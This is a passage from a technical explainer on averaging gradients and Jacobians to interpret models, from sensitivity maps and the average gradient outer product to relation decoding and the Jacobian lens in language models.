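For other distributions, the mean gradient can differ from the slope of the least-squares line. If x is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and f = x², the mean gradient is 2 but the line has a slope of 4, because least squares gives more weight to the steep part of the curve at large x.

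The gap can be larger if a feature takes only a few values. Let x be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let f = x + 10(x³ − x). The term in brackets is zero at both inputs, so the output is just x and the best-fitting line has slope 1. The derivative is 21 at both inputs, because it depends on how f behaves at values of x that never occur.

### How good is the linear fit?

The best affine fit can still be a poor one. For standard Gaussian inputs, meaning independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the spread of the local maps limits how poor. With ḡ as the mean gradient,

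variance left by the best affine fit ≤ ½ E‖∇f(x) − ḡ‖².

The right-hand side is half the total variance of the gradient, which is the sum of the variances of its entries.

To prove this, we can write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For one feature, the first four are 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. They are uncorrelated under the standard Gaussian, so their variances add. Differentiating the polynomial of degree k gives k times the polynomial of degree k − 1, and the mean square of this derivative is k times the variance of the original polynomial. For example, x² − 1 has variance 2 and its derivative 2x has mean square 4, while x³ − 3x has variance 6 and its derivative has mean square 18.

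The best affine fit removes the parts of degree 0 and 1, and subtracting the mean gradient removes their contribution to the gradient. Every remaining part has degree at least 2, so it adds at least twice as much to the variance of the gradient as to the error of the fit. With several features, we use products of these polynomials instead, and k is the total degree.

The product x₁x₂ reaches the limit exactly. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), with mean (0, 0) and total variance 2. The best affine fit is the constant 0, which leaves all of the output's variance, 1, unexplained.

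The bound also applies to the mean share from the previous section, the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the average squared length of the maps. If the inputs are Gaussian and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, a mean share of m implies that the best affine fit explains at least a fraction 2m/(1 + m) of the output's variance. This minimum is 67% for m = 0.5 and 95% for m = 0.9. If Gaussian features are correlated or have other variances, the analyst must first transform them into uncorrelated features with variance 1 and take the gradients with respect to those. There is no such guarantee for non-Gaussian inputs.

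A large spread of the gradients does not imply a poor fit. Consider a variant of the earlier sine-wave example,

f = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11 with a standard deviation of about 7. But the function typically departs from the line x by about 0.007. The upper bound on the error variance is 25, but the true value is 0.00005. The mean share is 2%, although the line explains more than 99.99% of the variance.

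An analyst can therefore infer from similar local maps that one affine map fits well. An affine map may still fit well when the local maps differ, so the analyst then has to compare its predictions with the actual outputs. The ripple is irrelevant to someone who wants to know the effect of changing x by 1, but it determines the result of changing x by 0.0001.

The ripple also affects how many inputs an analyst needs. With 100 random inputs, the average of the slopes has a standard error of about 0.7 around the true value of 1, whereas a line fitted to the same 100 outputs has a slope error of about 0.0007. But for an affine pipeline with 1,000 features, gradients are more efficient, because one gradient gives all the weights exactly, while a regression needs at least 1,001 outputs.

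### Averaging squares to avoid cancellation

The mean gradient of x₁x₂ is zero although the output depends on both features. Zero is the correct slope for a linear fit, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of importance.

Brain imaging researchers met this problem when they began to use nonlinear classifiers. Kjems, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*, introduced the sensitivity map as a general way to extract a brain map from a statistical model. The usual version averages the squared derivatives:

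sⱼ = E[(∂f/∂xⱼ)²].

Squares cannot cancel, and the sensitivity map of x₁x₂ is (1, 1). In these studies, f is usually the logarithm of a class probability.

*Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps* (Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, 2010) applied the map to kernel methods, which classify a scan by its similarity to the training scans. Its simulated images had four active regions, A, B, C and D. Regions A, B and D switched randomly between −1 and 1, and C was A multiplied by the class label, also −1 or 1. The class therefore equals the product of A and C, but it can't be predicted from either alone. A linear classifier got 50% right, which is chance, and a nonlinear one got 90%. If a classifier's output is exactly the product of A and C, the mean gradient is zero in all four regions, while the map of squared gradients is 1 in A and C and 0 in B and D.

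The same poster shows that two fitted models can be almost equally accurate while one produces much less reproducible maps. In scans of eight people tapping a finger of the left or right hand, a support vector machine was 99.1% accurate and a relevance vector machine 98.0%. Rasmussen and colleagues measured the reproducibility of the maps by training each classifier on separate groups of participants and correlating the results. Reproducibility was 0.86 for the support vector machine and 0.44 for the relevance vector machine. Their 2011 article of the same title extended the approach to scans of people looking at visual stimuli, where linear models did worse for some ways of labelling the scans.

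The average of a squared slope equals the square of the mean slope plus the variance of the slope. A feature can therefore score highly because its effect is strong and consistent, or because its slope fluctuates. For example, take

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) + 5x₂.

The squared map is (51, 25) and ranks x₁ first, although raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by about 1 and raising x₂ by 1 changes it by 5. The mean gradient, (1, 5), ranks them correctly. Squaring keeps meaningful slopes from canceling out, but it also preserves ripples and fitting errors.

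Readers of these maps also need to check whether the derivatives were squared. Tuckute, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Single-Trial Decoding of Scalp EEG under Natural Conditions*, adapted the method to electrical recordings from the scalp, and the derivative in their formula is not squared. Their classifiers distinguished responses to pictures of animals from responses to pictures of objects with an accuracy of about 57.5%, compared with 56.5% for always answering "object". With or without squaring, a map of such a classifier describes the classifier but is weak evidence about the brain.

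### The average gradient outer product

Squared maps discard signs, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have the same one. The average gradient outer product keeps more. It is the matrix

M = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

whose entry in row i and column j is the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ times ∂f/∂xⱼ. The diagonal is the squared map. The table compares the three summaries for standard Gaussian inputs.

| Function | Mean gradient | Squared map | Rows of M |
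|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| x₁x₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (x₁² + x₂²)/2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The off-diagonal entries of M distinguish the sum from the difference, but they do not give the overall sign, because f and −f have the same M. They also do not detect interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the features interact in x₁x₂ but not in (x₁² + x₂²)/2, yet M is the identity matrix for both, so telling these functions apart requires second derivatives.

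For a direction v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average squared slope along v. The eigenvectors of M include the directions along which the output is most and least sensitive, and the eigenvalues are the average squared slopes along the eigenvectors. For a ridge function g(w · x), M is a multiple of wwᵀ and has rank one, because the output changes only along w. For x₁x₂, both eigenvalues are 1, so two directions are needed. The leading share from the previous section is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

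If only a few eigenvalues are large, their eigenvectors span an "active subspace." The analyst can then model the output from the inputs projected onto that subspace, as the ferret study did with the principal components of each neuron's maps. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several other names for functions that vary only within such a subspace, including "multi-index" and "multi-ridge."

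For standard Gaussian inputs, the Hermite argument limits the error of this reduction. Each Hermite part of degree k ≥ 1 adds k times its variance to the average squared length of the gradient, so a function's variance is at most that average. Applying this bound to the dropped directions, with the kept ones held fixed, shows that the variance left unexplained by the kept directions is at most the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. For f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 0.01, and ignoring x₃ leaves an error variance of exactly 0.01.

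Ripples can make this method misleading too. For f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), the eigenvalues are 1 for x₁ and 50 for x₂. An analyst who keeps only the leading direction keeps x₂, which moves the output by at most 0.01 in either direction, and drops x₁, which determines nearly all of it. Dropping x₂ would have been safe despite its larger eigenvalue. Fitting a model to the reduced inputs would reveal the mistake.

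### Does the outer product match what networks learn?

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022; a preprint of work that appeared in *Science* in 2024) proposed that M also describes a network's weights. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction of the input. The paper's "neural feature ansatz" is the conjecture that training makes WᵀW proportional to M. The conjecture also covers later layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input. Later papers allow WᵀW to be proportional to a power of M instead.

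The chain rule explains part of the connection. If f(x) = h(Wx), then

M = Wᵀ E[∇h ∇hᵀ] W,

so M can only contain directions to which the first layer responds. M would be proportional to WᵀW if the average in the middle were a multiple of the identity matrix, but nothing in the formula requires that.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the weight matrices and the outer products was above 0.85. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97 on four tasks.

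They also used the diagonal of M as a map of pixels. One network detected whether a person was wearing lipstick with 90.8% accuracy on test images, and the diagonal highlighted the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the highlighted eye region lowered accuracy by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. This is good evidence for the map because the test changed the images and measured the network's response. A single map can work here because the eyes are in about the same place in every picture.

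M can also reveal features whose average effect is zero. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) used 50 features with random signs and a label that depended only on the sign of the product of two, three or four of them. Every mean slope of such a product is zero, but M has equal positive diagonal entries for the relevant features and zeros elsewhere. The researchers followed Radhakrishnan and colleagues in repeatedly fitting a kernel model, computing M and rescaling the inputs with it. This recovered the relevant features, although the number of training examples rose from 500 for two features to 5,000 for three and 50,000 for four.

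The same procedure raised average accuracy on 120 ordinary datasets from 83.7% to 85.1%. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative matrix from the conditions that weights must meet when training has converged, and using it instead gave 85.2%. They also constructed training problems in which the ansatz is provably false and M is almost uncorrelated with the weights.

A small network shows how M and the weights can disagree. Let

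f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Each pair of units adds up to a linear function, and together the pairs give f = 2x₁. The gradient is (2, 0) wherever it exists, so the only nonzero entry of M is a 4 for x₁. But WᵀW is four times the identity matrix, because the hidden units respond equally to both features. M correctly describes the function, even though the weights contain a dependence on x₂ that cancels before the output.

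*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training leads to such solutions in networks with one hidden layer that learn a linear function from Gaussian inputs. With four or more hidden units, infinitely many different sets of weights compute the function exactly, and all of them have the same M. The paper proves that ordinary training from very small initial weights nevertheless turns every hidden unit towards the direction of the linear function or its opposite, so WᵀW then matches M in direction. This match results from how the network was trained, so an analyst cannot infer it from the function alone.

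M also describes the fitted model, not the task. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) analyses a case with Gaussian inputs where the share of a fitted model's M that lies in the subspace of interest shrinks to zero. The share shrinks even when M is the exact average over the input distribution, so computing more gradients would not help.

### Sorting the maps into groups

To keep the signs, an analyst can average only maps that resemble one another. Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012) tried this in *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, using brain scans of six people who saw a flickering checkerboard on the left half of a screen, the right half, both or neither. They combined the conditions into two classes, "left or right" and "both or neither".

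This labelling makes the class a product of two variables. If u is 1 when the left half-field is active and −1 when it is not, and v is the same for the right half-field, then uv is 1 for "both" and "neither" and −1 for "left" and "right". The gradient of uv is (v, u), which is (−1, 1) for "left" and (1, −1) for "right". These two maps cancel when added, even though "left" and "right" belong to the same class.

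Rasmussen and colleagues joined each scan to its gradient and applied a clustering algorithm to the pairs. The algorithm found two clusters in each class, and these matched the original conditions, although its input did not include the condition labels. In one cluster, for example, scans from the "right" condition had an average weight of 0.99 and scans from the "left" condition 0.004. The signed maps of the clusters resembled those of a classifier trained on all four conditions separately.

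| Maps for the combined classes | Reproducibility between groups of participants |
|---|---|
| Signed average over a class | 0.36 |
| Signed average over a cluster | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Squared average over a class | 0.76 to 0.78 |

Clustering recovered some of the reproducibility lost to cancellation. The squared maps score highest partly because squaring makes agreement easier, since two maps that differ only in sign agree perfectly once squared.

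*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) presents Global Attribution Mapping, a method for tabular data that groups contributions instead of gradients. The method takes the absolute values of each input's attributions and divides them by their sum. It then sorts the resulting maps into K groups, using a distance based on how they rank the features. Each group's representative is its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike an average, a medoid is always the map of an actual input. The result is K maps, each with the number of inputs it describes.

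Ibrahim and colleagues tested their grouping method on data where only feature A predicted the class for one part of the inputs and only feature B for the rest. They trained a network on these data and computed attributions with LIME. When the two parts were equal in size, the method found a group of 953 inputs with 93% of the importance on A and a group of 1,047 with 95% on B. When A predicted the class for 75% of the inputs, the group for A contained 72% of all inputs.

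However, the groups depended on the attribution method. For the equal parts, integrated gradients gave groups of 610 and 1,390. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the group sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline, which also affects the contributions.

One of the two rank distances is also a poor measure of how much two maps differ. For each pair of features that the maps rank in opposite orders, it adds the product of all four importance values. The maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are nearly identical but have a distance of about 0.06, while the nearly opposite maps (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) have a distance of about 0.0001. The maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) have a distance of zero because they rank the features in the same order. With two features, the method can still separate the maps by which feature comes first, as the test required.

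Taking absolute values would also make the method treat w and −w as the same map, so it could not separate flowers for which larger petals favour *versicolor* from flowers for which they count against it.

User tests gave mixed support for the method. In one test, 55 online workers saw the group maps and were asked to remove the three least important features. In 94% of the responses, they chose the three that contained only noise. In another, 55 credit modelling practitioners compared the method with an existing one that selects a few representative LIME explanations. About a third preferred each method, and the rest preferred neither.

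### When objects move

All the summaries so far compare each feature with itself across inputs. This works if each feature always means the same thing, as a person's age or a sensor at a fixed place on the scalp does. But a pixel has no fixed meaning if objects can appear anywhere in the picture.

Suppose a classifier detects a four-pixel shape in a 64-pixel image, and each local map highlights only the shape. If the shape is equally likely to cover any pixel, the average map gives every pixel the same weight, even if the slopes are squared first. M does not help either, because maps of the shape in three non-overlapping places count as three separate directions, like the time-shifted maps in the speech example, although the classifier detects only one shape.

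Katakam (2026) tested this in *AGOP as Explanation* with networks that classified such shapes in 8 × 8 images. The single map is the diagonal of M, computed over the training images. The scores measure the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the shape, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | One squared map for all images | Gradient of each image | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
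| Fixed position, shape added to the background | 0.235 | 0.201 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Fixed position, shape multiplied with the background | 0.337 | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape moves and rotates | 0.080 | 0.225 | 0.540 | 0.061 |

When the shape stayed in the same position, the single map outperformed the maps computed for each image, most clearly when the background noise multiplied the signal and made individual gradients erratic. When the shape moved, the single map was barely better than a random one.

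In a fourth task, the class depended on an exclusive-or of pixel values, as in the brain scan example. The single map had a poor overlap score, but the paper also reports that its brightest pixel fell on the shape in 50% of cases, compared with 5% for a random map, so the map was still quite informative. Katakam concludes that all methods fail on this task because the slopes cancel on average, but squared slopes do not cancel.

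A larger test on rendered scenes gives the single map little support. The map scored 0.149, 37% higher than integrated gradients at 0.109, but a random map scored 0.130. The single map's brightest pixel never fell on an object.

Clustering offers a partial solution. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) grouped heatmaps of many images by spectral clustering, which links similar maps in a network and looks for tightly connected groups. Their heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide the output among the pixels. One group revealed that the classifier recognised horses by a watermark found in about 20% of the horse training images. A person checking heatmaps one by one could easily miss such a pattern, and an average over all images would dilute it.

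Similarity between heatmaps still depends on position. According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025), a watermark that appears in different places would probably produce a separate cluster for each place. Their method therefore averages by the name of each image part instead of by pixel. A segmentation model outlines parts of each image and labels them, for instance as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The analyst averages the heatmap within each part, takes the absolute value and then averages the results for each name across images. A watermark therefore contributes to the same average wherever it appears.

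The analyst also has to decide how to treat images that lack a part. Suppose a watermark has an importance of 10 in the 10% of images where it appears, and a mane has an importance of 4 in every image. Averaging only over images that contain the part gives 10 for the watermark and 4 for the mane. Counting a missing part as zero lowers the watermark's average to 1 and leaves the mane's at 4. The first method is better for finding rare shortcuts, and the second for describing typical predictions.

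To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images. Adding watermarks to the test images changed accuracy little until more than 25% of the zebras in training had one, but the table already showed a strong influence of the watermark from about 15%.

The table was less informative about how much the networks relied on the watermark, which ranked near the top whether they depended on it slightly or completely. Above 25%, the watermark's average rank among the parts improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At the upper end, the network used only the watermark and classified every unmarked zebra as a horse.

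The method also requires the relevant parts to be named in advance. Hinns and Martens gave the segmentation model a list of 12 parts and included "watermark" themselves. Clustering needs no such list, so it can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, provided the shortcut stays in one place.

*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, measures dependence more directly. It edits one named part of an image at a time and counts how often the predicted class changes. For a network trained on handwritten digits with a different background colour for each digit, changing the background to another digit's colour changed the prediction every time. The count depends on the kind of edit, since blurring a patch of snow may change little while blurring fur changes a lot.

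## Can a language model's Jacobians be replaced by their average?

A language model's Jacobians can often be replaced by their average when the questions are all of one narrow kind, such as questions about the capitals of countries. The average of eight Jacobians is enough to predict the model's answers to many new questions of that kind. An average over all kinds of text predicts the next word poorly, but it preserves directions that have a similar effect in many contexts, and researchers use it to read what a model's hidden layers contain.

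These maps start from a token's running vector at a middle layer of a transformer, instead of the raw input, and go to the vector at or near the final layer. Multiplying the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The question is again whether one matrix can replace all the later layers, whatever vector reaches them.

### An average for each relation

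Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built one map for each of 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One relation links musicians to their instruments, and GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be the middle-layer vector at the last token of the name, and F(s) the final vector from which the model predicts the instrument. Near one musician s₁,

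F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁),

where J₁ is the Jacobian at s₁. Averaging this approximation over eight musicians gives an affine map with

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

Hernandez and colleagues tested each map on new subjects for which the model's answer is correct. They converted the map's output into token scores and checked whether the top token matched the model's own top prediction. The share of matches is the map's faithfulness. It was above 60% for almost half of the relations. For company CEOs it was under 6%, although GPT-J predicted the correct CEO for 69 companies, and none of the other linear methods they tried exceeded 6%.

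A linear regression fitted to eight examples did worse than the mean Jacobian, probably because each Jacobian contains the slopes for all 4,096 entries of s.

The mean slope was too shallow, however, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by a constant β, set once per model (2.25 for GPT-J). They attribute the problem to layer normalisation, which does not pass on changes in the length of a vector. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a version that also scales part of the offset, which makes the role of β easier to see:

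mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

The first term is the same for every subject. Suppose it gives "trumpet" a score of 3 and "guitar" a score of 2, and the second term adds 0.6β to "guitar" for a certain guitarist. "Trumpet" still scores higher when β = 1, by 3 to 2.6, but raising β to 2.25 puts "guitar" ahead by 3.35 to 3. So the successful maps use the direction of the average Jacobian but not its size.

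Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps in reverse to change the model's answers. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they used an approximate inverse of W to calculate the necessary change in s, then applied it and ran the rest of the model. This step needs an inverse rather than a transpose because it changes the data. For almost all relations, with settings chosen for editing, the edits succeeded more often than the maps correctly predicted the model's answers. An average slope can therefore give a useful direction for an edit even when predictions made from it are often wrong.

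The maps can also recover a fact that the model does not output. In one test, each prompt contained a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence a third time. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer on 2% of 11,891 such prompts. The relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer on 54%.

### Which relations have a good average?

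The average Jacobian works especially well for grammatical relations. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested pairs such as a noun and its plural. They compared the full affine map with the mean Jacobian alone, without the constant term b.

| Relations | Affine map | Mean Jacobian alone |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms, GPT-J | 95% | 90% |
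| Other relations, GPT-J | 61% | 40% |
| Plurals in four languages, Llama-7b | 68% | 56% |
| Colours of things, Llama-7b | 70% | 19% |

For word forms in English, the matrix accounts for nearly all of the affine map's success. For colours, adding a fixed vector to s without a matrix already reached 45%, so much of the map's success comes from a shift that is the same for every subject. Xia and Kalita conclude that the pattern for word forms holds across languages, but the evidence is weaker there because the gap between the two methods is 12 points, compared with 5 in English.

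A map that works for one relation may also work for others. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 in any combination. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and do not encode the specific relation.

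Some of the overlap is less meaningful. A map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

Christ and colleagues trained their maps directly on the correct answers instead of averaging Jacobians, so their result may not fully carry over. For comparison, they also computed Jacobian averages for the 47 relations, which had a mean score of 0.41. These 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers, but a trained system with less than a million, shared among all the relations, scored higher. Memorisation of the training facts could explain part of its higher score. On held-out facts, the shared system matched or beat always guessing the most common answer in 34 of the 47 relations.

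Rohweder and colleagues asked whether they could predict which relations would have a faithful map. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. Their predictor, the entity lens, uses no information about the relation. For a country, it averages the Jacobians of other countries in the neutral prompt "… is known for", applies the average to the country's vector and ranks all tokens. They then checked how high the model's answer to the relation's question ranked.

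Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between this score and faithfulness was 0.74. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject, such as people, was left out. This suggests that a relation has a good linear map largely because the subject's vector contains the answer in a prominent form before the question is asked.

The exceptions depend on the number of possible answers. The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where almost every subject has a different answer, did worse than the entity lens predicted. The maps for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark did better than predicted because there are only a few possible answers. The map for universities also did better, because only the first token counts and the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

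One version of the entity lens subtracts the reference entities' vectors from the subject's before applying the Jacobians. Its output shows what distinguishes the subject from the references, so it depends on which references are chosen. For example, a French person's vector yields "French" when the references are Spanish people, but "French" largely cancels out when they are also French. The output of integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline in the same way.

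### One average for all text

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) averaged Jacobians over many kinds of ordinary text, without choosing a relation. They work at Anthropic, and most of their experiments use its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, has three steps.

1. Choose a layer ℓ and a position t in a prompt. A small change to the vector there affects the final vector at position t and at every later position t′, and each pair of positions has its own Jacobian.
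2. Average these Jacobians over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix J_ℓ per layer.
3. To read a vector h from layer ℓ in any text, multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U.

In one formula, the reading is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The tokens with the highest scores are the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later, on average across contexts. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the average gradient of one token's score, before the final normalisation, with respect to the hidden vector. J_ℓ h is only the part of the final vector that a linear map would attribute to h. It doesn't estimate the whole vector, because the formula has no offset.

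Computing the Jacobians for one prompt takes one backward pass for each entry of the final vector, which can mean thousands of passes. But Gurnee and colleagues found that an average over just 10 prompts outperformed the two rival methods described below, and that using all 1,000 prompts brought modest further improvements. Several changes to the method, such as taking medians instead of means, made little difference. Freezing the attention weights, as in the detached Jacobian, slightly increased the effect of the resulting directions on the model's output.

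The simplest alternative is the logit lens, which multiplies the middle-layer vector directly by the unembedding matrix. This is equivalent to setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. The other alternative, the tuned lens, fits an affine map for each layer so that the output matches the model's actual next-token prediction.

For the main test, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one example, the model has to identify Mars from a description before it can answer "red". The J-lens showed "color" in the earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" almost throughout, because it is trained to predict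 the answer.

The J-lens recovered the known concepts best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. A concept counted as recovered if it ranked high enough at any layer, so every method had many chances to recover it, and all had the same number.

A reading could be right through correlation alone, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the vectors. On prompts with several steps of reasoning, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either rival method. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also produced the expected answer more often than swapping along the rivals' directions.

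The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see intermediate steps, not the answer. But it means J_ℓ cannot replace the later layers if the aim is to reproduce the model's output. The J-lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian poorly describes such a long chain of stages. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

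### What survives the averaging

The average of several matrices can behave unlike any of them. For example, the Jacobians diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1) each preserve one direction and shrink the other to a tenth, but their mean, diag(0.55, 0.55), scales both directions equally. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a version with many dimensions, in which every matrix has rapidly decreasing singular values but those of the mean all approach the same number.

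They also computed 768 individual Jacobians in each of four models, on texts ranging from Swahili encyclopedia articles to recipes. When they plotted the singular values in two dimensions, the mean Jacobian stood apart from the individual ones. The mean therefore can't be treated as a typical Jacobian, though the plot doesn't show how badly it would predict the response in a given context.

To find out what the mean retains, Ostrow and colleagues follow a single direction v through the average. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, where the lag is the number of tokens between the change and its effect. Three quantities describe the response Kv:

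- magnitude, the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags;
- lag coherence, the fraction of that length that remains after averaging the responses over lags within each context;
- context coherence, the fraction of the remainder that survives averaging over contexts.

The product of the magnitude, the lag coherence and the context coherence is exactly the length of Jv, where J is the mean Jacobian. For example, suppose the output is one number and we look at two lags in each of two contexts. The responses are 4 and 2 in the first context, and 1 and −3 in the second. The magnitude is the average absolute response, (4 + 2 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.5. The averages within the contexts are 3 and −1, with an average size of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The product is 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, the size of the mean response.

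The mean Jacobian therefore gives more weight to directions whose effect is large, steady from one token to the next and similar across contexts. Effects of opposite sign cancel, as they do in any mean gradient. The product of the two coherences resembles the mean share described earlier, but it is computed for one direction and without the squares.

None of the three quantities depends on how much the activations vary along v. This may explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that changing J-lens directions strongly affects the model's output even though combinations of a few of them account for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden vectors.

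Ostrow and colleagues measured the three quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, from the middle layer to the last. They computed the mean Jacobian on 512 Wikipedia articles and tested its 50 leading directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, magnitude and both coherences fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth, and the directions were more coherent than random ones. Principal components and two methods for finding slowly changing or predictable signals showed no such clear order, although in Qwen3-14B the principal components after the fifth matched the mean Jacobian's directions in magnitude.

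The leading directions have the largest product by construction, at least on the text used for averaging. The measurements show that all three factors contribute and that the order holds on other kinds of text. The analysis covers only one layer per model and one source of text for the average. It also examines the matrix's leading directions, whereas the lens reads a vector through token directions, each a mixture of many leading directions.

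Ostrow and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, which let them control the factors separately. When the variables differed only in how long they tended to persist, the lens ranked them in order of persistence, as the theory predicts. When they differed in how fast they rotated through a cycle of states, it ranked the slowest first in nearly every run. In a third test, one variable's meaning flipped at random between contexts, so its context coherence should have been zero, but in the transformer it was much higher.

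An analyst can weight the lags instead of taking a plain average over them. Multiplying the Jacobian at each lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging makes the lens emphasise effects that oscillate at frequency ω. In the small transformer, changing ω brought out the variables that rotated at the matching speed. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that this weighting could reveal grammar, which varies from word to word, but they have not tested this in a large model.

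### Is the average a linear fit?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give another account of the J-lens, based on Stein's lemma. If the hidden vectors are Gaussian, the mean Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit from hidden vectors to later final vectors, and the lens is approximately the best linear readout. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden vectors in transformers are far from Gaussian. The vectors' distributions have heavy tails, and a few activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

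Yan and colleagues allow for this by deriving an exact formula for the difference between the two slopes and estimating it for each layer of Qwen3-8B. The difference shrinks towards the final layer, as does the error that any linear map would make. But their total adds the squared error in the slopes to the squared error in the output, which are not comparable. The slope error first has to be converted into an output error using the covariance Σ of the hidden vectors. If E is the difference between the slopes, the correct extra term is the trace of EΣEᵀ.

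The two slopes can differ even if the vectors are Gaussian, because the final vector also depends on the other positions in the text. Suppose the final vector is a single number y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activations at two positions, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 everywhere, so its average is 1. A regression of y on x₁ alone has a slope of 1.5, since x₁ also helps to predict x₂. Stein's lemma would apply to a regression on all the positions together, but the J-lens uses one position at a time. This may partly explain why the tuned lens, which is fitted to predictions, gives the answer early when the J-lens does not.

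Yan and colleagues also measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a token to itself or to a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or depend on, many other positions. This finding does not depend on the Gaussian argument.

They then rebuilt the lens from only the largest Jacobians. On six tasks, the average number of places in the text and layers where the lens showed the correct intermediate concept was

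| Pairs of positions kept | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
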